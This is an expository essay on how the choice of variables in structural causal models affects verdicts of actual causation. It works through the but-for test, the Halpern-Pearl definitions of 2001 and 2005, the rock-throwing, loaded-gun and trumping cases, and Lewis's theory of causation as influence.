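# Mechanism variables and actual causes: whether a richer causal model changes what caused what

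## What a causal model is and how it is asked for causes

An actual cause is a particular event that brought about a particular outcome, such as the dropped match that burned down one forest. Philosophers have tried to define actual causes since the eighteenth century, and judges need the concept to assign blame. Since about 2000, many definitions have used structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations that give the value of each variable in terms of the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, these models are now the most popular way to connect causes with claims about what would have happened otherwise. The idea of writing causal influence as equations goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the modern framework, and he and Joseph Halpern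 used it to give an influential definition of actual cause in *Causes and Explanations* (2001), which they revised in a second version of the paper (2005).

Whoever builds such a model must choose its variables. The same fire can be modeled with three variables or ten, and adding a variable can turn a cause into a non-cause or the reverse. Researchers have argued since 2001 over how much a causal verdict should depend on that choice.

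### Particular causes and general ones

Actual causation is the relation described by sentences like "The drought caused the famine", which concerns one drought and one famine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts this sentence with "Drowsy driving causes crashes", a general claim that a tired driver who gets home safely does not refute. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock adds in *Pearl on Actual Causation* (2021) that claims about actual causation depend on how events actually played out, that people usually make them after the fact, and that they bear on moral responsibility and legal liability.

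General knowledge about causes is not enough to determine what caused a particular event. Lightning and arsonists both cause forest fires, but an investigator cannot conclude from this whether arson caused a particular fire.

### The but-for test

Under the most familiar test, which lawyers call the but-for test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. David Hume expressed the same idea in 1748 when he wrote that with a cause, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

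The but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English and American law. Justice Antonin Scalia, in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), treated it as part of the ordinary meaning of the word "cause". He wrote that if a baseball team wins 1 to 0 on a home run by its first batter, everyone agrees that the victory resulted from the home run, but if the team wins 5 to 2, it would be odd to say so. The case concerned a man who died after taking heroin with several other drugs. The medical experts could not say whether he would have lived without the heroin, and the US Supreme Court held that merely contributing to the death was not enough for the dealer's twenty-year minimum sentence.

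The test fails in cases of overdetermination, in which two or more events each suffice for the outcome and none prevents the others from taking effect. Suppose that lightning strikes a dry forest while an arsonist drops a lit match in another part of it, and that either would be enough to burn the whole forest down. If either had been absent, the other would still have burned the forest down, so the test counts neither as a cause, even though both set the forest alight.

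Courts do not accept that result. Scalia conceded that they relax the test for such cases: if one attacker stabs a victim while another independently shoots him in the head, and both wounds are fatal, the law will generally hold the stabber liable for the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that liability is universal when both sufficient causes are the acts of culpable people, and that courts almost always impose it when the other cause is a natural event, as in the arsonist's case. So the judgment people want is fairly clear, but it is hard to find a rule that yields it.

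### Variables, equations and interventions

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use the forest fire to show how a model works. It has three variables whose values the equations determine:

- L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not.
- ML is 1 if the arsonist drops the lit match and 0 if not.
- F is 1 if the forest burns and 0 if not.

A further variable, U, is exogenous, meaning that no equation in the model explains its value. Variables inside the model are called endogenous. U represents what the modeller takes for granted or does not care to explain, such as the dry wood, the oxygen in the air, the weather and the arsonist's motives. Its value is a pair of digits, the first of which fixes L and the second ML. A context is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. The models discussed here contain no loops, so one can solve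 the equations in order, and each context leads to exactly one solution.

The remaining equation is for F. If either event suffices for a fire, the equation is F = L ∨ ML, where ∨ means "or", so F is 1 when at least one of L and ML is 1. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the disjunctive model. If a fire needs both events, the equation is F = L ∧ ML, where ∧ means "and", and the model is the conjunctive one. In the context (1,1), both events occur, so L = 1 and ML = 1. The disjunctive model gives F = 1 ∨ 1 = 1, and the conjunctive model gives F = 1 ∧ 1 = 1. The forest burns in both models, so nobody could tell from what actually happened which model is correct.

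They differ under intervention. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. We write L ← 0 for preventing the lightning in this way. The results below are for the context where both events occur.

| Intervention | F in the disjunctive model | F in the conjunctive model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| L ← 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ML ← 0 | 1 | 0 |
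| L ← 0 and ML ← 0 | 0 | 0 |

The but-for test compares the top row with the row for a single intervention. In the conjunctive model, the lightning and the match both pass, since removing either one prevents the fire. In the disjunctive model, both fail, since the forest burns unless both are removed.

An equation in such a model has a direction, much like an assignment in a computer program, so intervening on a variable can change what lies downstream of it but nothing upstream. Low air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer, but nobody can raise the pressure by pushing up the needle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, on which the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the cooking of the meat depends on the flame. With the gas on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the meat comes out well done.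 If something outside the model forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays on high.

Recent work still uses these definitions of model, context and intervention. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), despite its title, reviews them in nearly the same form.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that it is not circular to search for actual causes with a model that already contains causal information, because the equations describe the results of all the interventions the model can represent, whatever in fact took place. We cannot tell from F = L ∨ ML alone whether lightning struck, or even whether there was a fire. A claim about the actual cause needs the equations, the actual values and a rule for combining them. The but-for test is one such rule, but the disjunctive model shows that it is too strict.

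### Dependence under a contingency

The usual repair still tests for dependence, but under altered circumstances. In the disjunctive model, the fire does not depend on the lightning in the actual circumstances, because the match would have started it anyway. If ML is set to 0, the forest burns with lightning and survives without it. The setting ML = 0 is called a contingency, and under it the fire depends on the lightning. Likewise, the fire depends on the match under the contingency that no lightning strikes. The conjunctive model needs no such change, since the fire already depends on each event while the other keeps its actual value. Halpern and Pearl therefore count both events as causes in both models. Hitchcock notes that one later definition instead treats the two events in the disjunctive model as parts of a single joint cause.

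A contingency in this sense need not be likely. It is a case where some mechanism breaks down while the context stays the same, as when the arsonist intends to drop the match but something stops him.

If every contingency is allowed, however, the method finds too many causes. Halpern and Pearl take from legal writing the case of two fires advancing toward a house. Fire A arrives first and burns the house down, but fire B would have burned it down a little later. This is preemption, in which one event causes the outcome and prevents a backup from causing it. Most people say that fire A destroyed the house and fire B did not. Fire A fails the but-for test because the house would have burned anyway. It counts as a cause once contingencies are allowed, because if nobody had started fire B, whether the house burned would have depended on fire A. But the same reasoning makes fire B a cause, under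 the contingency that nobody started fire A. Roughly, Halpern and Pearl respond by allowing only contingencies that do not interfere with the causal process actually at work. Applying that restriction requires a model that represents the process.

### What the world settles and what the modeller chooses

The two fires at the house show why every verdict about causes depends on a particular model. A stands for fire A being started, B for fire B being started and H for the house burning. The equation is H = A ∨ B, and in the actual context all three variables are 1. This is the disjunctive forest fire model with different letters. Swapping A and B changes neither the equation nor the values, so any rule that uses only these must give the two fires the same status, whichever reached the house first.

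To tell them apart, a modeller has to add a variable. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that a model of preemption must contain one whose value differs according to which event was the actual cause. They compare this to a lawyer showing which of two gunmen fired the fatal shot by pointing to the side from which the bullet entered. A variable that records how the outcome came about is called a mechanism variable, and the model before its addition is called the naive model. The standard example since 2001 has been two children throwing rocks at a bottle, but the house example is enough to show the effect of adding a mechanism variable.

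Let R be 1 if fire B reaches the house while it is still standing. Fire A gets there first whenever it burns, so R = B ∧ ¬A, where ¬ means "not". The house burns if A = 1 or R = 1, so H = A ∨ R. In the actual context, R is 0. The rule for contingencies in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. If we hold R at 0 and remove fire A, the house survives, so fire A is a cause. In the story, holding R at 0 corresponds to firefighters arriving in time to stop fire B. If we remove fire B instead, the house burns whatever else we hold fixed, because A remains 1, so fire B is not a cause. In the naive model, neither fire is a cause by itself under the same rule, but both are causes under a rule that also permits contingencies contrary to fact.

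So two investigators could agree on every fact about the house, including which fire came first, and still disagree about the cause because their models include different variables. Is one of them wrong?

Halpern and Pearl accept that what counts as a cause depends on the model. In 2001 they asked whether a change in representation can turn a non-cause into a cause, and answered "It can and it should!" They call this dependence a feature of their approach, "not a bug". They think it rightly shifts the argument to which model better represents the aspects of the world that matter, and people already argue that way in court and elsewhere.

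Halpern and Hitchcock argue that once a modeller has chosen the variables, it is an objective matter which equations are correct, and one can in principle check them by intervening. The choice of variables and their possible values is to some extent subjective, and they conclude that judgments of actual causation are too. They contrast this with the prevailing view among philosophers that causation is something to analyse much as a chemist analyses a molecule.

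Only variables in the model can be causes, so the choice of variables matters even in simple cases. A modeller who leaves oxygen in the background has ruled it out as a cause of the fire, which is sensible in most forests but perhaps not on Mount Everest. The effects being modelled also limit the choice. If a stuck door opens only to a solid push, a variable with two values is enough. If any push also sets off a burglar alarm, the modeller needs three values, because a gentle push and no push now have different effects.

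After a car crash, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup, and both can be right because a crash has many causes. The disagreement between the investigators at the house is harder to resolve, because they use the same rule but only one of them counts fire A as a cause on its own. The same problem arises in engineering. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), which deals with the diagrams engineers use to trace how faults combine into a system failure, gives two logically equivalent models of a doorbell. One has an extra variable that only combines two of the others, and an event that is a cause in the simpler model is not a cause in this one.

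Hitchcock names two basic conditions that a model must meet. It must give the variables the values they actually had, and it must imply only true claims about what would have happened under interventions. The naive model of the house meets both conditions, and so does the model with R. The two models also give the same result for every intervention on A and B, since A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A) has the same value as A ∨ B for all four combinations of values of A and B. So if one of the investigators is wrong, the mistake is not in any of the equations.

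## 2001 to 2005: two added variables in the rock-throwing case

Most later work on this problem relies on a story devised by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it. Intuitively, Suzy's throw still caused the bottle to shatter, and Billy's did not.

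Halpern and Pearl found in 2001 that their definition of actual cause gives the common-sense answer in the rock-throwing case only if the model includes variables that show which rock hit the bottle. In 2003 Hopkins and Pearl published a case about a prisoner and a loaded gun in which the definition gave the wrong answer. Halpern and Pearl changed the definition in response, although adding a variable would have solved that problem too.

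### The definition clause by clause

To test whether an event X = x caused an outcome, one first divides the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Informally, Z contains X and the variables on the causal path from X to the outcome, and W contains the rest, which may still affect what happens. One then picks a value x′ that X did not actually have, and a value for each variable in W, which together form the contingency.

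In the 2005 version of Halpern and Pearl, X = x is an actual cause of the outcome, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually happen.
- AC2: For some choice of Z, W, x′ and contingency, both of these hold:
  - (a) If we set X to x′ and all of W to the contingency, the outcome does not happen.
  - (b) If we set X to x, the outcome happens, whichever variables in W we set to the contingency and whichever variables in Z we set back to their actual values.
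- AC3: No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

In the conditions below, φ is the outcome, w is the contingency, and z* stands for the actual values of Z. The brackets contain the interventions, and the formula after them describes the result. AC2(a) is [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. AC2(b) is [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

AC1 excludes events that never took place. AC3 is needed because the definition allows a candidate cause to consist of several events. If dropping a match causes a fire, dropping a match and sneezing would also satisfy the first two conditions, but AC3 removes the sneeze.

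AC2 is the main condition, and it has two parts. Part (a) is the but-for test, which requires that the outcome would not happen without the cause, applied under a contingency. Part (b) formalizes the requirement that the contingency not interfere with the actual causal process. If the contingency only holds variables at their actual values, part (b) is satisfied automatically, because nothing has changed when X is x. Part (b) therefore restricts only contingencies that set some variable to a value it did not actually have.

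The 2001 definition had a weaker part (b). It already allowed us to reset any of the variables in Z, but it required the outcome to hold only with all of W at the contingency values, not also with some of them left to behave as they actually did. Strengthening part (b) changes the result for the loaded gun but not for Suzy and Billy.

Neither version requires the variables along the path to keep their actual values. Halpern and Pearl explain why with an example in which two people vote on a measure that passes if at least one supports it. Both vote in favour, and a machine records the total, M = V₁ + V₂ = 2. To test whether the first vote is a cause, we use the contingency V₂ = 0. If the first voter then votes against, M is 0 and the measure fails. If she votes in favour, M is 1 and the measure passes, and it still passes if we set M back to 2. Her vote is therefore a cause, just as it is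 in a model without the machine. If the definition required M to stay at 2 under the contingency without being set to 2, neither vote alone would be a cause. Adding a variable for an intermediate step therefore need not change what counts as a cause.

### Without the added variables

The naive model of the rock story has three variables. ST is 1 if Suzy throws, BT is 1 if Billy throws, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters. The equation is BS = ST ∨ BT, and all three variables are 1 in the actual case.

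To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we put BT in W and choose the contingency BT = 0. If Suzy doesn't throw either, BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so AC2(a) holds. If she does throw, BS = 1 whether we set BT to 0 or leave it at 1, so AC2(b) also holds and her throw is a cause. But the argument still holds if we exchange ST and BT, so Billy's throw is a cause too.

Calling both throws causes would be right in a different story, where the two rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. Halpern and Pearl object that the naive model fits both stories equally well. Changing the definition of actual cause would not help, because the model is symmetric between the two throws, just as the naive model of the two fires is symmetric between the fires.

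### With the added variables

Halpern and Pearl therefore add two mechanism variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. The equations become:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

Suzy's rock hits (SH) if she throws it. Billy's rock hits an intact bottle (BH) if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters (BS) if either rock hits. Both children actually throw, so SH = 1, BH = 1 ∧ 0 = 0 and BS = 1 ∨ 0 = 1.

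| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither child throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws, with BH set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contingency BT = 0 still shows that Suzy's throw is a cause. If neither child throws, the bottle stays intact, which satisfies AC2(a). If Suzy throws, her rock hits and the bottle shatters, whether or not Billy throws. Setting SH back to 1, BH back to 0 or BS back to 1 does not change this, so AC2(b) holds.

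Hitchcock uses another witness, closer to the facts. He holds BH at 0, its actual value, and removes Suzy's throw. Then SH = 0 and BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so the bottle survives. AC2(b) needs no separate check because BH has not changed. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would normally have shattered the bottle. Holding BH at 0 prevents this and leaves only the effect of her throw through SH.

To show that Billy's throw is not a cause, we have to show that every contingency fails. BS must be in Z, since otherwise the contingency would fix the outcome. That leaves two cases, depending on whether BH is also in Z.

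Suppose first that BH is in W, so the contingency fixes its value. Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through BH, so BS has the same value whether or not he throws. But AC2(a) requires BS to be 0 when he does not throw, and AC2(b) requires it to be 1 when he does, so the two conditions cannot both hold.

Now suppose that BH is in Z, on the path from Billy's throw to the bottle. AC2(a) requires the bottle to survive when Billy does not throw, so the contingency must prevent Suzy's rock from hitting it (SH = 0) by setting SH or ST to 0. When Billy does throw, BH becomes 1 and the bottle shatters. However, AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even if we set BH back to its actual value of 0. In that case BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0 (the last row of the table), so the bottle survives although Billy has thrown, and AC2(b) fails.

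So Billy's throw is not a cause. As people say about the story, his throw could have shattered the bottle only if his rock hit it, and his rock did not hit it. Both cases fail with the whole contingency in place, so the 2001 and 2005 definitions give the same result.

The second case also shows why AC2(b) covers every subset of Z. Under the contingency ST = 0, with SH left in Z, Billy's throw would pass if we could not reset any variables, as the rows for neither child throwing and for only Billy throwing show. It would also pass if we had to reset all of them, because SH would return to 1 and the bottle would shatter. Billy's throw fails because we can set BH back to 0 while leaving SH at 0, and then the bottle does not shatter.

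### How to record which rock hit

Halpern and Pearl also consider putting this information into the model by giving BS three values instead of adding SH and BH: 0 if the bottle stays whole, 1 if it shatters as a result of Suzy's rock, and 2 if it shatters as a result of Billy's. Suzy's throw then passes the ordinary but-for test for BS = 1, because without it BS would be 2. Billy's throw is not a cause of BS = 1. Halpern and Pearl reject this model because it "borders on cheating". The modeller must already know which throw was the cause to apply the words "as a result of", so the model almost contains the answer.

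In 2005 Halpern and Pearl conceded that the same charge could be made against SH and BH, since strictly the shattering of the bottle, not Suzy's hit, keeps Billy's rock from hitting an intact bottle. They replied with a version that records the state of the bottle at successive times and gives the same verdict without naming whose rock hit. Even without that version, the charge is weaker here than against the three-valued BS. A camera could record whether a rock touched a bottle, so the modeller needs no view about causes to fill in the value.

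A single variable for which rock hit would not work either. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a variable H that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. In that model, one rock or the other hits whatever the value of H, so no contingency makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw. H cannot represent both rocks hitting or neither hitting, and the test of Suzy's throw needs the case in which neither hits. With separate variables, the modeller can set SH and BH independently.

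### A variable that tells the causes apart

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from the rock-throwing case that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value differs depending on which event was the cause. Here that variable is BH, which is 0 because Suzy's rock shattered the bottle and would have been 1 if Billy's had. This conclusion comes from the 2005 paper by Halpern and Pearl, from which Halpern and Hitchcock took the discussion almost word for word.

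The courtroom example of the two gunmen also comes from that paper. In that example, the side from which the bullet entered corresponds to BH. The time of death might also play this role if the second shot would have killed the victim a few seconds later, but the difference doesn't have to be one of time.

The moral gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, because the outcome must also depend on the new variable. Suppose we add a variable to the naive model for whether broken glass scratches Billy's rock, with the equation BT ∧ ¬ST, and keep BS = ST ∨ BT. The new variable is 0 because Suzy's rock broke the bottle, and it would be 1 if Billy's had. But whether the bottle shatters doesn't depend on the scratches, so setting this variable back to 0 doesn't change BS, and Billy's throw still passes the test. In the courtroom, the side of entry matters because it shows which bullet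 reached the victim, and the death depended on that.

Some cases of preemption need no extra variable to distinguish the actual cause from the backup. Hitchcock describes one in which Billy lets Suzy throw first at a window and would throw only if she did not. The equation for his throw is BT = ¬ST, and BT is actually 0. If we hold BT at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the window stays intact, so her throw is a cause in a model with only three variables. Philosophers call this early preemption, because the backup stops before the outcome occurs. The bottle story is a case of late preemption, because Billy's rock is still in the air when the bottle shatters.

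The distinction was a serious problem for the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory, which requires only that a cause be linked to its effect by a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before it. Hitchcock shows that, in a causal model, what counts as a cause under this definition also depends on the choice of variables. When Billy waits for Suzy, her throw counts as a cause only if the model has a variable for the flight of her rock. The flight depends on her throw, and the breaking of the window depends on the flight, because by then Billy has already decided not to throw. Adding such variables does not help in late preemption, where the shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, since Billy's would have hit it otherwise.

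Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that added variables change the verdicts only if they change the structure of the paths by which one variable affects another. This would explain why adding SH and BH changes the verdict when many other additions would not. The naive model has two paths to the shattering, one from each throw. The richer model has a third, which runs from Suzy's throw through SH to BH and then to BS. By contrast, a variable for a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire would only add a step to an existing path. Halpern and Hitchcock offered this account as an intuition and called for a mathematical treatment.

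### The loaded gun

In the rock-throwing case, the definition was sound but the model was too coarse. The problem in Hopkins and Pearl's case is harder to diagnose. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't fire it. C loads and fires his, and the prisoner dies. With D for the death, the equation is D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, and the actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1.

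C's shot is plainly a cause, and it passes the ordinary but-for test because without it D = (1 ∧ 0) ∨ 0 = 0. A's loading should not be a cause, because nobody fired the gun that A loaded. The 2001 definition nevertheless makes it one, as we can show by putting B and C in W and considering the contingency in which B shoots and C does not.

| Test of A's loading | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
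| What actually happens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AC2(a): A does not load, full contingency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AC2(b), 2001: A loads, full contingency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AC2(b), 2005: A loads, only C changed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this contingency, the prisoner lives if A does not load the gun and dies if A does, so both parts of the 2001 test hold. The contingency removes C's shot, which would otherwise hide any effect of the loading. The problem is that it also adds a shot by B, which never happened and without which the loading has no effect.

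Under the 2005 clause, A's loading is not a cause, because the prisoner must also die when we apply only part of the contingency. If we remove C's shot and leave B as he was, D = (1 ∧ 0) ∨ 0 = 0 and the prisoner lives, so AC2(b) fails. Every other contingency fails too. AC2(a) requires the prisoner to survive when A does not load the gun, so the contingency must include C = 0, and applying C = 0 alone always gives the bottom row of the table.

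The other repair keeps the 2001 definition and adds a variable E = A ∧ B, which represents A loading the gun and B firing it. The equation for the death becomes D = E ∨ C, which gives D the same value as before for every combination of A, B and C. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, describes E as capturing the idea that the prisoner can die in two ways.

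The argument now runs as it did for Billy, with E in the place of BH:

- If E is in W, the loading cannot affect the death, so AC2(a) and AC2(b) conflict.
- If E is in Z, AC2(a) still requires C = 0. When A loads the gun, we may set E back to its actual value of 0, and then D = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. The 2001 version of AC2(b) fails.

Adding E creates no new path to the death. It only joins the paths from A and B before they reach D, yet under the 2001 definition it changes A's loading from a cause to a non-cause. This example does not refute Halpern and Hitchcock's suggestion about paths, because they were using the 2005 definition, under which A's loading is not a cause with or without E. But it shows that whether an added variable matters can depend on the definition.

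### Changing the definition or the model

Halpern and Pearl changed the definition, which Hitchcock thinks was unnecessary. He regards the loaded gun as another case of preemption whose structure the simple model fails to capture, and he compares adding E to adding SH and BH. The added variables are comparable, but the two simple models fail for different reasons. The naive rock model is symmetric between the two throws, so only a richer model can separate them. The loading and C's shot already play different roles in the equation for the prisoner's death, and a better rule can use that difference.

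Halpern later proved that adding suitable variables can always make the 2005 clause unnecessary. Keeping the 2001 definition has technical advantages. Under it, a cause is always a single event, while under the 2005 definition two events can be a cause together although neither is one alone. The 2001 test also seems easier to compute. When every variable has two values, deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete, which means that a proposed proof can be checked quickly but no known method always finds one quickly. The 2005 test appears to belong to a harder class.

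Halpern notes, however, that adding variables is not always natural. Beer and colleagues used these definitions to find the causes of errors in software, where the program's specification determines the variables. Some of their examples need the 2005 clause to give the right answer. Without a principled way to choose new variables, it is unclear how to automate such an analysis. Halpern did not settle on either version. He wrote that more experience was needed and that the two versions give the same answer in many cases.

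The modeller also can't include every variable that comes to mind. In another of Hitchcock's examples, Suzy throws a rock at a window, and Billy leaps in and blocks the rock, so the window stays intact. Nobody would say that Suzy's throw caused the window to stay intact, and it isn't a cause under the 2001 definition if the model has variables only for the throw, the block and the window. But suppose the modeller adds a variable for Suzy's rock flying toward the window and holds it at its actual value of 1. If Suzy does not throw, Billy does not block, but the rock is somehow in the air anyway and the window breaks. Her throw now counts as a cause of the window staying intact under the 2001 definition. The 2005 clause does not exclude this contingency, because the rock's flight keeps its actual value.

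Halpern and Pearl called the three conditions of 2005 preliminary, and their final version lets the modeller forbid certain combinations of values, such as a flying rock that nobody threw. This repair also adds information to the model, so even the revised definition leaves part of the decision to the modeller. Someone who prefers to keep the 2001 definition and add E has to explain why the firing of a loaded gun should have its own variable when the flight of Suzy's rock should not.

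## 2000 to 2010: recording when, how strongly and in what manner the outcome happened

A modeller can also enrich a model by giving an existing variable more values. A variable that records only whether the house burned could also record the hour or the heat of the fire. Halpern and Hitchcock call the new variable a refinement of the old one if each old value corresponds to a set of new values. For example, "the house burned" corresponds to all the hours at which it could have burned.

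Recording when and how the outcome happened looks promising for preemption, because the backup would often have produced a slightly different outcome. Fire B, for example, would have destroyed the house a little later than fire A did. An investigator can also read a clock or a thermometer without first deciding which fire was the cause, whereas to assign a value to the three-valued bottle variable, which recorded whose rock broke the bottle, the investigator had to decide the cause first.

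### Whether, when and how

Lewis's *Causation As Influence* (2000) built a new theory of causation on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a fairly radical revision of his earlier theory, made in response to doubts about how that theory handled preemption.

In the simplest version of the idea, events are fragile, meaning that any change in an event's timing or manner would make it a different event. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. That would have been a different shattering, so the actual one depended on her throw. Lewis thinks this reasoning is sometimes right. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him, but that would have been a different death. Usually, though, we accept that the same event might have happened a little later. We can't then treat the shattering as fragile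 just because we are looking for its cause.

Lewis therefore leaves open how much an event can change before it becomes another event. He instead considers its alterations, which are very specific versions of it or very specific events similar to it. One event influences another if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of the first would have led to different alterations of the second. This is a pattern of dependence "of how, when, and whether upon how, when, and whether". One event causes another if a chain of such influences links the first to the second.

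If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, thrown it sooner, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Therefore, only her throw significantly influenced the shattering.

In 1998, the philosopher L. A. Paul had proposed, more narrowly, that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened or would have happened later. Lewis objects that this counts events that hasten an effect as causes but not events that delay it, whereas he counts both.

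### The major and the sergeant

Timing does not help in a kind of case that Lewis credits to the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who calls it trumping. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. If the orders had conflicted, they would have obeyed the major. Lewis and Schaffer conclude that the soldiers advanced because of the major's order and not the sergeant's. Unlike in the bottle case, where Suzy's rock stopped Billy's from hitting an intact bottle, both orders reach the soldiers, and nothing has to stop the sergeant's order on the way.

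Suppose M and S are 1 if the major and the sergeant, respectively, order an advance and 0 if they stay silent, and A is 1 if the soldiers advance. The equation is A = M ∨ S, as in the disjunctive forest fire. These values cannot represent conflicting orders, so no equation for A can express the rule that the major prevails. If 0 instead stood for an order to halt, the equation would be A = M, but the model would have no value for silence and would leave out the fact that the soldiers obey the sergeant when the major says nothing.

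Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to give each variable a third value, 2, for some other order or action. The soldiers do what the major orders if he gives an order, and otherwise what the sergeant orders:

| What the soldiers do (A) | S = 0 (silent) | S = 1 (advance) | S = 2 (other order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 0 (silent) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| M = 1 (advance) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M = 2 (other order) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

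The table sets out Lewis's argument. In the actual case, M = 1 and S = 1. Changing the major's order to 2 changes what the soldiers do, so his order passes the ordinary but-for test. The sergeant's order fails it because every entry in the middle row is 1, so changing his order makes no difference to what they do.

The 2005 definition nevertheless counts both orders as causes, because it allows the contingency that the major is silent. Under that contingency, the soldiers advance if the sergeant orders it and stay put if he doesn't. They also advance if the sergeant gives his order and the major does what he actually did, so AC2(b) holds. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) reports the same result for both the 2001 and the 2005 definitions. *What caused what?* (2017) calls this arguably counterintuitive and proposes a quantitative measure on which the major's order is the only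 cause. The automated method in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) also identifies the major alone as the cause whenever he gives an order.

The result did not trouble Halpern and Pearl, because they did not fully share Schaffer and Lewis's intuition. For anyone who wants to count only the major's order as a cause, they offer a model with an extra variable, SE, for the sergeant's effective order. SE equals S if the major is silent and 0 if he gives any order, and the soldiers follow SE only when the major is silent. In this model, the sergeant's order fails the test in the same way as Billy's throw. If we silence the major but keep SE at its actual value of 0, the soldiers do nothing, even though the sergeant has told them to advance.

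SE may not represent anything in the world. Lewis had considered the possibility that hearing the major puts a block in a soldier's brain, which stops the signal from the sergeant. He replied that we don't know whether this happens, and on his account we don't need to find out, because the pattern of influence already favours the major. Halpern and Pearl think that we do need to find out. They describe another possible strategy, in which a soldier first checks whether the orders conflict and, if they do not, pays attention only to the sergeant, perhaps because he speaks more clearly. It would then make sense to call the sergeant's order the cause. They conclude that the story is ambiguous and that each model makes one reading of it precise.

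More values help only if the equation for the outcome uses them. In Schaffer's other example of trumping, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell later that day, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Halpern and Pearl first let the variable for each spell record whether the magician cast it in the morning or the evening. Both spells still count as causes, because the prince becomes a frog whichever spell came first. To exclude Morgana's spell, they have to add variables for which spell was effective.

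### The bottle at successive times

Halpern and Pearl's time-indexed model of the bottle also uses added variables, but none of them says whose rock hit. Suzy throws at time 1 and Billy at time 2. For each time i, Tᵢ is 1 if someone throws, Hᵢ is 1 if a rock hits the intact bottle, and BSᵢ is 1 if the bottle is in pieces. The same equations hold at every time:

- Hᵢ = Tᵢ ∧ ¬BSᵢ₋₁
- BSᵢ = BSᵢ₋₁ ∨ Hᵢ

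A rock hits the bottle if someone throws one and the bottle is not already broken. Once broken, the bottle stays broken. The bottle is whole at the start, so BS₀ = 0.

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw (T) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hit (H) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottle broken (BS) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome is BS₃ = 1. Suzy's throw is a cause under the contingency that Billy does not throw. Billy's throw could matter only if the bottle were still whole at time 1, so the contingency has to make BS₁ = 0. His rock then hits and breaks the bottle, but under AC2(b) we can set H₂ back to its actual value of 0. The bottle then survives, so his throw is not a cause.

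A single variable K for the time of the shattering, with the values 1, 2 and "never", would be less effective at ruling out Billy's throw as a cause. Suzy's throw passes the but-for test for K = 1, since without it K would be 2, and Billy's throw is not a cause of K = 1. But under the 2005 definition, Billy's throw is still a cause of the bottle shattering at all. If Suzy does not throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on whether Billy throws, and this model has no H₂ to set back to 0.

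Halpern and Pearl also use the time-indexed model to argue against defining causes as events that hasten or delay an outcome. Suppose Joe can't drink his favourite cocktail on Tuesday night because the bottle is broken. Suzy's throw caused this as well as the shattering, although Billy's rock would have left Joe without his drink at exactly the same time and in the same way. The example counts against a theory that requires a direct effect on the timing, but Lewis's theory can handle it because Suzy's throw influenced the shattering, which in turn influenced whether Joe could drink. This gives the chain that Lewis requires.

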